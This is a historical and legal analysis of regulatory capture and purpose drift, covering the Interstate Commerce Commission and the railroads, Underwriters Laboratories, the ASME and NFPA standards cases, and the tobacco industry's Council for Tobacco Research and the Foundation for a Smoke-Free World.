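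Huntington, then an instructor in government at Harvard, explained the change through political support. An agency needs more supporters than opponents to keep its budget, powers and independence. Until the First World War, the ICC's supporters were farmers, shippers, the public and sympathetic presidents. It then lost most of this support. It had already stopped the worst abuses, so shippers became less active. People moved to the cities, which weakened the farm vote, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little enthusiasm for restrictive regulation. The railroads, meanwhile, had decided to accept the commission, and it needed their cooperation to carry out its growing duties. In Huntington's account, the commission turned to the railroads because they were its only remaining strong supporter.

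His first evidence is the level of freight rates. The commission approved a large increase in 1920 and ordered a 10 per cent cut in 1922, but it did not restore the pre-war relation between freight rates and other prices. It last refused a general increase outright in 1926.

| Index, 1913 = 100 | Freight rates | Wholesale prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1924–29 (approximate) | 165 | 140 |
| 1945 | 173.8 | 151.6 |
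| 1949 | 231.2 | 222.1 |
| 1950 | 229.5 | 231.4 |

Huntington argued that the commission allowed the gap in return for the railroads' support. Charles Morgan, an analyst at the ICC, disputed this in *The ICC Re-examined*, an exchange with Huntington published in 1953. Morgan pointed out that the index moves when the mix of goods changes, even if every individual rate stays the same, and Huntington conceded that this was "quite valid". Morgan also argued that the commission had to consider what it cost to run a railroad, whatever happened to the price of wheat or cotton, and that the railroads had on average earned less than a fair return. The second objection is more damaging because Congress had ordered a fair return, so rates that stayed above other prices do not by themselves show that the commission favoured anyone.

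The commission's decisions in the 1920s also look less uniform when examined case by case. Some historians believe that Republican appointees turned it toward the railroads, noting that in 1922 it said it could make railroads share terminals, but by the later 1920s it was refusing to do so. Revell reads the same group of cases differently. In a 1922 case, one of Wilson's own appointees wanted to leave the railroads freer than the majority did. In 1928 the supposedly conservative commission made one railroad continue to share twelve miles of main line with a rival, and Joseph Eastman, a commissioner well known for favouring public ownership, dissented. Revell concludes that the commission's customs, procedures and precedents protected it from a good deal of outside pressure. These cases concern tracks and terminals, so they don't affect Huntington's rate figures, but they weaken the idea that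 the commission had simply changed sides by 1925.

### Trucks, barges and the policy of 1940

The evidence of railroad influence becomes much stronger in the 1930s, when trucks began taking the railroads' business. In its 1932 annual report, the commission admitted that there was "substantially no demand" for protecting shippers from high trucking charges. The demand for regulation came mainly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates for trucks. The commission endorsed regulation that year.

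Railroad representatives helped draft the legislation that became the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. Farm organisations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed it. The truckers' association came to support it after the ICC promised a separate bureau for trucking, though the commission later stripped that bureau of several functions. The Act required the commission to preserve the advantages of trucking, encourage sound economic conditions in the industry and prevent destructive competition. The commission, which had been created to hold railroad charges down, now also had to keep truckers' charges from falling too far.

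In 1940 the railroads won a similar extension to barges and coastal ships, although farmers and most ship and barge operators opposed it. But some members of Congress feared that the commission was too close to the railroads, and the 1940 Act gave the commission the fullest statement of purpose it ever had. The statement called for "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation" to preserve the advantages of each. It also listed reasonable charges, fair wages and a transport system adequate for commerce, the post and national defence, and required the commission to apply the whole law with these aims in view.

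Huntington's case is that the commission was anything but impartial. He cites well over a hundred of its decisions, of which these are among the more telling:

- From 1937 to 1940 the commission made truckers prove that a competitive rate cut was justified, but did not require this of railroads. It continued after Congress gave both industries the same wording on the subject in 1938.
- It let railroads set some rates by the extra cost of carrying a load, while truckers had to cover a share of their fixed costs too. If a load cost either of them $10 in fuel and wages and $5 in overheads, the railroad could charge $11 and the trucker had to charge $15.
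- In 1940 southern railroads filed lower freight classifications for some 3,500 commodities to win traffic back from trucks. The commission let them take effect without even suspending them for investigation.
- Between 1930 and 1934 railroads facing competition from ships and barges filed 136 requests for exemption from the short-haul rule. By April 1935 the commission had granted 88 and denied 19.
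- It allowed railroads to charge more for grain that had reached Chicago by barge than for grain that had come by rail, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 1947.

The commission also shielded the railroads from antitrust law. In 1932 the major western lines signed an agreement on how to settle disputes over rates. Members of the commission knew about it for eleven years without requiring the railroads to file it. The Justice Department learned of it in 1943 and asked for a copy, and the railroads cancelled the agreement within two weeks of providing one. The commission then lobbied alongside the railroads for the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, which allowed it to exempt joint rate-setting from antitrust law. Congress passed the act over President Truman's veto in 1948.

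The railroads defended the commission in return. In 1950 Truman proposed to strengthen the chairmen of six regulatory commissions, and railroad witnesses dominated the Senate hearings. The Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that the other five commissions "succumbed" to reorganisation, but his footnote records that the Senate rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission on the same day. Railroad support clearly helped the ICC, but it cannot explain the vote on the communications plan.

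Morgan responded to most of these criticisms, arguing that truckers needed protection from ruinous competition among themselves and that Congress had asked the commission to provide it. In Morgan's view, the railroads supported wider regulation out of self-interest, which implied no alliance with the commission, and the commission often displeased them, for example by denying them special low rates for trainload quantities. Some of the figures are weaker evidence than Morgan thought. Of 29 decisions on rate agreements under the 1948 Act, the commission had approved six as filed and sixteen with conditions, which is a high rate of approval. The unequal burden of proof is even harder to explain away, because the commission applied the same statutory language to two competitors and reached opposite results.

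Huntington replied to Morgan that he had described whom the decisions helped without judging whether they were wise. A claim of capture under the three-part test needs that judgement, or at least a standard of the public interest to measure the decisions against. Congress set such a standard in 1940 by requiring impartiality. Huntington's evidence is strongest when measured against it, but much of that evidence comes from decisions made before 1940.

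### Weingast's test of the life cycle

If Bernstein was right, a commission that has begun to serve its industry should not return to serving the public. Weingast tested this on the budgets of agencies other than the ICC. He reasoned that serving a scattered public costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so the money Congress grants should show whom it wants the agency to serve. Under Bernstein's life-cycle theory, support for costly work on the public's behalf should fade once the reform movement does and never recover. If an industry had designed the agency for itself, Congress should never have paid for much of that work. Weingast's own "political cycles" model allowed support to recover whenever enough voters began to care about the issue again.

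Weingast compared the three theories in five areas of regulation: consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. His own model described events best in four of them, and none of the three worked for the Food and Drug Administration. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, had spent years protecting small businesses from competition before it returned to antitrust and consumer work. He called the results tentative, and some of the budget series are very short. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's series covers only fiscal years 1974 to 1976, which is too short to show how an agency changes as it ages.

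The ICC's early history also fits political cycles better than a single life cycle. The commission was weak in its first two decades and strongest when it was 19 to 30 years old, after public anger at the railroads had revived. Its later budgets are harder to interpret. Its average staff fell from about 2,440 in 1940 to an estimated 1,634 in 1953, which Huntington took as proof that Congress had lost sympathy with it. Morgan blamed a general drive to cut spending and pointed out that some other commissions had fared worse.

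### Deregulation and abolition

Huntington wanted Congress to break up the ICC and move its work into the Commerce Department. The commission lasted another 43 years, and in that time its interests diverged from the railroads'. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Railroad Policy Under President Eisenhower* describes a rigid commission known for taking years to decide requests to change rates. By the early 1960s the railroads wanted freedom to cut their rates and win back traffic. President Kennedy recommended giving them much of that freedom, but the ICC objected.

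Truckers had meanwhile come to favour regulation because the commission's licences kept out new competitors. *The Common Carrier Under Modern Conditions* gives the usual economists' explanation that regulated carriers form a cartel and accept regulation to moderate competition. If the ICC was still serving an industry in the 1970s, it was at least as likely to be trucking as the railroads.

A series of huge railroad bankruptcies pushed Congress to act. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 removed most of the commission's control over freight rates and made it federal policy to let competition set them wherever possible. A separate law that year opened trucking to competition. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* summarises Phillip Longman's view that the railroads' resurgence afterwards shows how costly the old controls had been. Langlois (2021) attributes deregulation mainly to a mismatch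 between the postwar rules and a changing economy. In 1995 Congress abolished the commission and gave its remaining duties to a small board within the Department of Transportation.

The bankruptcies make it hard to argue that the commission consistently served railroad interests after 1920, though it may have favoured the railroads at times. It could protect them from trucks in one case and stop them from closing a loss-making line in the next.

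### How far the ICC meets the three-part test

The answer changes with the period, partly because the standard does.

| Period | Public-interest standard in the law | Shift toward the railroads | Railroad action that could have caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887–1906 | Reasonable rates and equal treatment | Yes, but the courts imposed it | Yes, through lawsuits |
| 1906–1920 | The same, with power to set maximum rates | No, until wartime increases in 1918 | They asked for increases and mostly failed |
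| 1920–1935 | A fair return for railroads as well as reasonable rates | Yes on rates, largely as Congress had ordered | Little direct evidence |
| 1935–1950 | Sound conditions in trucking, then impartiality from 1940 | Probably, against trucks and barges | Strong for the new laws, indirect for the decisions |
| 1950–1995 | Impartiality, then competition from 1980 | Doubtful | They increasingly wanted less regulation |

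The strongest evidence for capture is the commission's treatment of trucks and barges between 1935 and 1950. The railroads' intent is unusually well documented there, since they testified for the laws they wanted and helped draft one of them. The evidence is weaker on why commissioners decided individual cases as they did. Huntington showed that the commission and the railroads kept helping each other, but he produced no record of a commissioner deciding a case to keep the railroads' support. Many commissioners may simply have believed that the country needed healthy railroads, which is roughly what Congress had told them in 1920.

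## Private standards bodies: Underwriters Laboratories, ASME and NFPA

Congress wrote the Interstate Commerce Commission's purpose and could rewrite it. Many American safety rules come instead from private organisations that choose their own purposes. The firms whose products they judge often pay them fees or sit on their committees. Three such organisations are well documented because of lawsuits. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests products for fire and other hazards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which covers wiring in buildings.

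### How a private standard comes to bind people

A new rule often starts as a proposal from a manufacturer that wants to sell a product. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes this process at the NFPA around 1980. The association revised its electrical code every three years, and a panel of specialists considered each proposed change. If the panel approved, members at the next annual meeting could adopt or reject the change by a simple majority. The association had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and government officials. ASME left much of its work to volunteers from industry and government, and earned fees from publications and services related to its codes.

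Neither NFPA nor ASME can order anyone to follow its codes. But many state and local governments enact NFPA's electrical code with little or no change, many insurers refuse to cover buildings that depart from it, and UL normally will not list a product that fails to meet it. By 1982, 46 states had adopted ASME's boiler code.

Cities rely on these codes because they would otherwise have to write their own. The boiler code ran to about 18,000 pages, and few cities employ anyone who could check or replace it. A steel manufacturer made much the same point to the Supreme Court in 1988. The justices added that governments also trusted a process they considered nonpartisan.

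Any product standard is partly an agreement not to make or buy products that don't meet it, and courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of such agreements among competitors. But the Supreme Court thought that a standard could help competition if experts judged on the merits and the procedure restrained members who wanted to stifle a rival. Most lower courts therefore weigh a standard's benefits against its harms instead of condemning it outright.

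Someone must also test products against the standard. *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Arnold, 1942), a tax decision, describes how UL did this in the late 1930s. A manufacturer applied in writing and paid a fee that depended on the work involved. If the product passed, UL described it on cards for about 250 subscribers and in annual lists available to anyone on request. To stay on the lists, the manufacturer had to pay for continuing inspection. If the product failed, UL told only the manufacturer. A buyer who doubted a product could not ask UL to test it.

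The manufacturer owed UL the test fee whether or not a product passed, so the fee gave UL no direct reason to pass a bad one. But if UL approved a product, it could also collect inspection and label fees for as long as the manufacturer kept making it.

### Who paid Underwriters Laboratories

UL grew out of an inspection of the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Builders had run miles of electrical cable through buildings faced with plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover the site. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young engineer from Boston, to inspect it. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised company history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), Merrill had earlier urged the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the board declined. After the fair, fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers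 agreed to back the idea, and Merrill opened a laboratory in a hayloft above a fire patrol's stables.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, provided about $300,000 to finance the company that took over the work in 1901. Its members wanted fewer fires because they paid for the damage. Their interests largely matched the public's, but fire insurers lose little when an appliance electrocutes someone.

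By 1937 manufacturers' fees supplied about 99 per cent of UL's income, though it is unclear when manufacturers became the main payers. Insurers still controlled UL. Officers of fire insurance companies held 13 of the 15 trustees' seats, and the National Board alone had 198 of roughly 214 votes. This separation of funding from control probably protected the tests, because manufacturers who wanted a quick pass had no vote, and the voters worked for companies that would have to pay if a listed product caused a fire.

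UL claimed exemption from income tax as a charitable, educational and scientific organisation. The Board of Tax Appeals refused the claim in 1942, and a federal appeals court agreed the next year. Judge Minton (1943), in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, wrote that "financial gain and business advantage" had prompted UL's creation and that any benefit to the public was incidental. But the insurers gained when products were safe, so serving them and protecting the public called for much the same tests, and the ruling does not by itself show that UL was captured from the start.

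Murdock, a tax board member who dissented in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, thought public safety was UL's main purpose. Murdock stressed that UL chose its own tests, that manufacturers had no say in them, and that UL tried to charge no more than cost and refunded part of what it collected. The dispute was over tax, so nobody had to establish whether UL had ever passed a dangerous product.

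In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company. UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022) describes how three organisations now divide the work. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, does research; UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes standards; and UL Solutions, the commercial company, tests and certifies products and sells software and advice.

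In April 2024 UL Standards & Engagement sold 38.87 million shares in the testing company on the stock market at $28 each. UL Solutions (2024) told investors that the company received none of the money, which came to almost $1.1 billion before costs. The nonprofit has sold more shares since, but it kept a class of shares with ten votes each, which gave it about 94 per cent of the votes in February 2026. The insurers' association is not part of this chain of control. UL Standards & Engagement, which writes UL's standards, now owns most of a company that charges manufacturers for testing against them.

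Customers still pay for the testing, as they did in 1937, but outside shareholders now hope to profit from it. The company has told investors that it intends to increase its "share of wallet" with customers and expand its margins. UL Solutions (2026) reported that adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and depreciation, rose by three percentage points in 2025 to 25.9 per cent of revenue. Ongoing certification, which only approved products need, brought in about 33 per cent of revenue that year, and certification tests brought in 28 per cent. About 65 per cent of the company's global and strategic accounts also bought its software or advice. The company lists a conflict of interest between testing and advice among the risks to its accreditation and reputation.

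The stated purpose of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has changed less than its finances. The texts below come from a magazine interview with Merrill, the 1936 charter, UL's *Living Our Mission* (2014) and UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Date | Stated purpose | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | "doing something for manufacturers and buyers and users and property-owners everywhere" | Insurers' start-up money; the share from fees is unclear |
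| 1936 | "to reduce and prevent loss of life and property from fire, crime, and casualty", working "for service and not for profit" | Manufacturers' fees |
| 2014 | A safer world, reached by means that respect people and the environment and that also promote business | Customers' fees, paid to a for-profit company |
| 2026 | "Working for a safer world", with the ambition to be customers' "most trusted" partner | Customers' fees, with outside shareholders |

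Business was part of UL's stated purpose well before 2014, though comparing only the 1936 and 2014 texts might make it look like a later addition. Merrill had put manufacturers first in the list in 1913, and the 1936 charter also named contracts with manufacturers among UL's purposes. The clearest loss is the phrase "not for profit", which no longer describes the testing company.

Evidence on whether the tests became stricter or more lenient is missing for all three periods. UL's old lists include only products that passed, so they don't show how many it rejected. Independent retests of listed products and long-run fire rates for listed and unlisted products would help.

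UL's business figures are weak evidence of whether it favours the companies that pay it. About 99 per cent of its 500 largest customers from each of the previous four years were still customers in 2023. Lenient testing could explain that, but so could good service or customers' need for the UL mark to sell their products. Researchers have run experiments on whether auditors are more lenient with the firms that pay them, but not with UL's auditors. Proposals to copy UL for AI systems therefore have to rely on its reputation.

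### The boiler letter

A heating boiler that runs low on water can explode, so ASME's code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to a certain level. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling a different type, a fixed probe with a short time delay. The delay kept the probe from shutting off the fuel needlessly when the water surged and bubbled. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel.

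Justice Blackmun (1982), in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp*, described what followed. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. The letter went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller vice president.

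As was routine, an ASME employee passed the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin. Treating the reply as "unofficial" let Hardin answer without consulting the other members, though he had helped to write the question. The employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

According to the reply, with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The reply omitted an obvious solution, mounting the probe higher. If the water can fall one centimetre during the delay, a probe two centimetres above the limit is safe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

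Hydrolevel found out from a former customer and complained. In June 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning paragraph that James had suggested, and buyers remained wary. James's part in the first letter did not come out until testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had to sell everything except the lawsuit for salvage value. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because its officers had acted with its apparent authority, even if they acted only to help their employers.

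### The steel vote

Electrical wires in large buildings run through tubing called conduit, and in 1980 nearly all of it was steel. Indian Head, which made PVC plastic conduit, proposed that the 1981 electrical code allow it. The NFPA's panel approved the proposal, which then went to the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980 for a decision.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, tried to win the vote by recruiting new members. A manufacturers' association held two planning meetings that January and February, where everyone agreed to bring as many voters as possible, according to the 1987 appeals ruling, *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. The steel side recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their membership, registration and attendance. Allied alone recruited 155, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical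 products, and the wife of a sales director.

At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. It would have passed if five of the recruits had stayed at home. If all 230 recruits voted as planned, the other voters favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164.

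A jury later found that Allied had subverted the NFPA's process without breaking any of its rules. It put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. Allied argued that antitrust law protects lobbying, and that it was only trying to influence legislation because governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that a firm may argue its case before a standards body or lobby a legislature, but cannot expect immunity when it fills a private body with voters who share its financial interest.

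### Safeguards

Manufacturers know how their products fail, so a standards committee without them would lose expertise. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends their participation if the committee has a balance of interests and everyone discloses their own interests and acts in good faith. A balance rule typically sorts members into groups, such as manufacturers, users and inspectors, and limits how many seats each group can hold.

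Such a rule would probably not have changed either outcome. The NFPA's panel had approved the plastic conduit, and the steel side won at a general meeting where any member present could vote. At ASME, Hardin kept the letter from the rest of the subcommittee. As an executive of an insurance company, Hartford Steam Boiler, he might even have helped a committee look balanced. But the conglomerate ITT had a controlling interest in Hartford and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. Disclosure of who owned members' employers and who had drafted each inquiry would have been more useful than balance.

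Internal reviews also failed. The NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because it found that the steel side had circumvented the rules but not violated them. ASME investigated after the *Wall Street Journal* reported Hydrolevel's troubles in 1974, but it never discovered James's role and concluded that its officials had acted properly.

Antitrust liability had more effect. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing all written technical inquiries about its codes along with its answers, and in a few cases its review found technical errors, which it corrected. Justice Powell, dissenting in the case, had doubted that an association could protect itself this way, since ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and he feared it might stop answering them. He also thought it unfair that the two companies that had benefited settled for a total of $800,000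 while the trial court ordered ASME to pay over $7 million, a sum the appeals court sent back for recalculation.

Lawsuits also come late, as Hydrolevel found, and antitrust law mainly helps competitors that a standard shuts out. If every manufacturer in an industry wanted a weak standard, none would have a reason to sue.

The value of a trusted mark partly fills that gap. Manufacturers pay for UL's mark because insurers, inspectors and shops trust it, and UL Solutions lists damage to its brand first in its summary of risks to investors. The incentive to protect that trust is weaker for slow failures, such as a cable that starts a fire fifteen years after UL approved it.

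### Drift or single decisions

Sponsors captured single decisions in the boiler letter and the steel vote, but the justices recorded no change in either body's stated purpose. Neither decision lasted. ASME partly corrected its position within fourteen months, and the NFPA allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987.

In both cases the sponsor wanted the stricter rule because it would keep a rival out. Stigler expected industries to seek barriers to entry like these. A strict standard therefore does not prove that the body that set it is independent of its sponsors.

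The evidence of intent is far stronger here than for most claims of capture. Allied admitted conspiring with other steel interests to exclude plastic conduit. In November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on, citing success in "influencing the various code making bodies to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this "a planned strategy" and credited it with helping the company win more than 70 per cent of the market. If that was accurate, the 1971 letter was part of a longer pattern, which would come closer to regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. But the executive was arguing for a colleague's job and may have exaggerated, and the court record documents only the Hydrolevel affair.

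It is harder to say how far the steel vote went against the public interest. In 1980 there was a scientific basis for concern that burning PVC could give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings, and the jury accepted that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The harm the jury found was to competition, so someone who cared only about fire safety could have defended the result, but could hardly have defended the method used to get it.

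Purpose drift is more likely at UL, because its main source of income changed, the insurers' association lost control of it, and it gained outside shareholders. The wording of its stated purpose has moved slightly toward its customers, but there is no good evidence on whether its tests have. UL's files could probably settle much of this if they show failure rates for comparable products before and after 2012.

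## The tobacco industry's research council, 1954 to 1998

Any evidence that Underwriters Laboratories has become more lenient is probably in its private files, but lawsuits in the 1990s made public millions of pages from the files of American cigarette companies. Many of those pages concern a research body that the companies founded in 1954 as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and closed in 1998. The council paid for research on smoking and health and reported on it to the public, and the companies presented it as independent. Its role was close to that of an advisory body, since it set no rules and inspected nobody.

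### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark medical article supported their finding in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. They could fund research and publicize the scientists who doubted the link, so that smokers would think it was still in dispute.

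The committee resulted from that meeting. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran it for the companies from an office one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building.

The public first heard of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee on 4 January 1954, through its full-page advertisement *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco organizations, including growers' groups, signed it. *TIRC Announced* reports that it ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people. The advertisement played down recent experiments on mice and pledged to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". The companies also said that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business.

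A researcher who compared only the council's statements of purpose from 1954 and 1971 would find almost no drift. The later one, in the charter written when the council became a corporation, said that it existed "to aid and assist research into tobacco use and health" and to give the public factual information on the subject. The charter left out the words "all phases," which had appeared in the 1954 statement.

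The private record is different. In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote to its president that the industry had followed a single strategy "for nearly twenty years". According to the court's findings, as reproduced by SourceWatch, Panzer described this as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", and listed encouraging objective research as another part. Panzer did not work for the council and was writing about the whole industry, so his memo was not an instruction to the council's staff. But "nearly twenty years" dates the strategy to about the time of the Plaza Hotel meeting.

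### How the council spent its money

The *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* describes in detail how the council worked. McAllister was the council's last scientific director. When he testified for the companies in the federal case that ended in the 2006 judgment, he was a part-time consultant to the dissolved council.

The council had no laboratory and gave grants to scientists at universities and hospitals. A scientific advisory board of established researchers discussed the applications and ranked them by secret ballot. The scientific director made the final choice and followed the ranking closely. The council funded most projects for three years, one year at a time. The first director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known cancer geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes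 that the associate director, Robert Hockett, had held a similar post at the sugar industry's research foundation.

The tobacco companies controlled the size of the council's budget. From 1971, their representatives sat on a board of directors that approved it each year, and the companies then paid it. Until 1991, every chairman was a retired tobacco executive.

| Type of funding | Years | Who chose the research | Amount |
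|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grants | 1954–1999 | The scientific director, on the advisory board's ranking | 1,335 grants, over $300 million |
| Research contracts | About 1970 to the early 1980s | The council, with the advisory board's advice | About 30 contracts, $15 million |
| Special projects | 1966–1990 | The companies, on their lawyers' recommendation, according to the government | Not included in the council's totals |

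The Department of Justice (2003) alleged that company lawyers recommended the special projects, six cigarette manufacturers approved them, and lawyers then administered them. Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, classed the projects as joint research "directed by defendants' executives and lawyers". She discusses them alongside "witness development", the preparation of scientists who could testify for the industry. She also describes several special accounts that lawyers used to pay for research outside the council.

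Historians call this kind of gradual change layering. Lawyers began selecting projects alongside the scientists without replacing them, so the council could still describe its advisory board truthfully. The two selection processes overlapped somewhat. In 1978 the directors authorised the council's lawyers to check that projects stayed within its legal powers, and for several years those lawyers also reviewed some of the ordinary applications. McAllister understood that they also represented one or more of the companies.

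### What the companies did with the research

The council sent its annual reports to medical school libraries, deans and science writers, and it issued newsletters and press releases. Research in progress was useful to the companies whatever it eventually found, because when a new study linked smoking to disease, they could reply that scientists were still investigating and that the industry was paying for the work. This reply would work just as well after twenty years, as long as the question stayed open.

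Kessler accepted that scientists did not reach a consensus on the link between smoking and disease until the Surgeon General's report of 1964, although the evidence had been growing since 1953. An honest committee could therefore have called the question unsettled in 1954. But Kessler also found that in the 1950s the companies began a joint campaign to deny a link they acknowledged in their own internal documents.

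### Closure in 1998 and the judgment of 2006

The council closed as part of a legal settlement, not because it had finished its work or run out of money. In June 1997 the companies agreed with several state attorneys general to disband it if Congress passed a planned tobacco law. The law failed, but the council had already stopped approving new grants. Minnesota had sued the council, the cigarette companies and the Tobacco Institute, according to the Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master*. The companies settled in May 1998 and agreed to dissolve the council.

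The council sent about 341,000 pages of research files to the Food and Drug Administration in the summer of 1998 and formally dissolved on 6 November. Later that month the companies reached a much larger settlement with 46 states, which also required the council to dissolve. The last payments to grantees went out in March 1999.

The federal government sued in the same year under a racketeering law. After a nine-month trial without a jury, Kessler issued an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) summarises her conclusion that "overwhelming evidence" proved an illegal racketeering enterprise. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that, over some fifty years, various defendants "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents to protect themselves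 from lawsuits and regulation. She found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government had listed.

The penalties were light. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that an earlier appeals ruling had prevented the judge from imposing heavy financial penalties. The government had hoped to recover $300 billion in profits, but The Washington Times (2009) reported that the appeals court again refused to allow it.

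### The defence, and a test of it

The best argument for the council is its list of grantees. By McAllister's count, it funded about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions, and they published at least 6,400 papers that acknowledged its funding, nearly all in peer-reviewed journals. At least 35 grantees belonged to the National Academy of Sciences at some point. Seven won Nobel prizes, including Harold Varmus, who studied the genes that turn healthy cells cancerous and later directed the National Institutes of Health. McAllister also compared the advisory board favourably with the panels that judge applications for government grants.

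The court's findings could be true even if those scientists were all honest. Suppose a council pays for ten studies of lung cancer. Three are on viruses, three on heredity, three on cell division and one on cigarette smoke. A panel of excellent scientists picks the best proposals on each topic, and the researchers publish whatever they find. All ten papers may be correct, but by choosing the questions, the sponsor has still given newspaper readers the impression it wanted, that lung cancer has many possible causes and smoke is one of them.

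The grants fit this explanation fairly well. Several prizewinners studied basic processes, such as how cells mark damaged proteins for destruction. That work was valuable to medicine, but it could not help a smoker decide whether to stop. More than half of the papers also acknowledged money from government agencies or public health organisations. This outside funding is good evidence of the papers' quality, but also suggests much of the research would have gone ahead without the council.

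The contracts are harder to fit into this account. Most paid for experiments in which animals breathed smoke, or for preparations for them. These experiments addressed the central question directly, and one laboratory alone received about $12 million. McAllister explained that a funder uses a contract when it wants an answer to a specific question and can't wait for a proposal. The council therefore knew how to commission decisive research, yet contracts made up less than 5 per cent of the $317 million it spent outside the special projects. Some ordinary grants also paid for smoke inhalation experiments, so the true share spent on such work was higher. Counting how many of the 1,335 grants could have produced evidence against cigarettes would settle how far the choice of questions was skewed.

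Even a generous count would not explain the special projects. The companies already had an advisory board to choose good science, so they would not have needed lawyers to run a separate list if that was all they wanted.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The American settlements did not bind Philip Morris International, a separate company that sells cigarettes outside the United States. In 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, with the stated goal of ending smoking worldwide, and pledged $80 million a year for 12 years. *Heated tobacco products* reports that the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health refused to work with the foundation because they regarded its money as tobacco money.

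The foundation focused mainly on "harm reduction", which means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. The foundation is harder to judge than the council because the company sells such products, so its interests and smokers' health might partly coincide.

*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compares over 700 documents and other items, collected over four years, with a list of methods that tobacco, food, drug and other companies have used to influence science. The foundation's first pledge agreement, from 2018, made the money conditional on research into harm reduction, so the sponsor had limited the questions before the first study began. The agreement also described the foundation as "free from influence" by its funder. In 2020 the two parties changed this to "free from improper influence"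 and added that the foundation could exchange information with the funder. This change is a small but clearly dated example of a stated purpose moving toward a sponsor.

The foundation's publications often followed the same pattern. One survey asked smokers whether they smoked after meals or with coffee, and the researchers criticise such surveys for ignoring outside influences like advertising and packaging. The foundation invited one of its grantees to review the paper on a platform where authors choose their own reviewers. The grantee praised it without declaring the connection, while the other reviewer asked for several revisions. A journal printed nine articles by the foundation's staff and grantees in a special issue whose two editors had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached a notice of concern to all nine.

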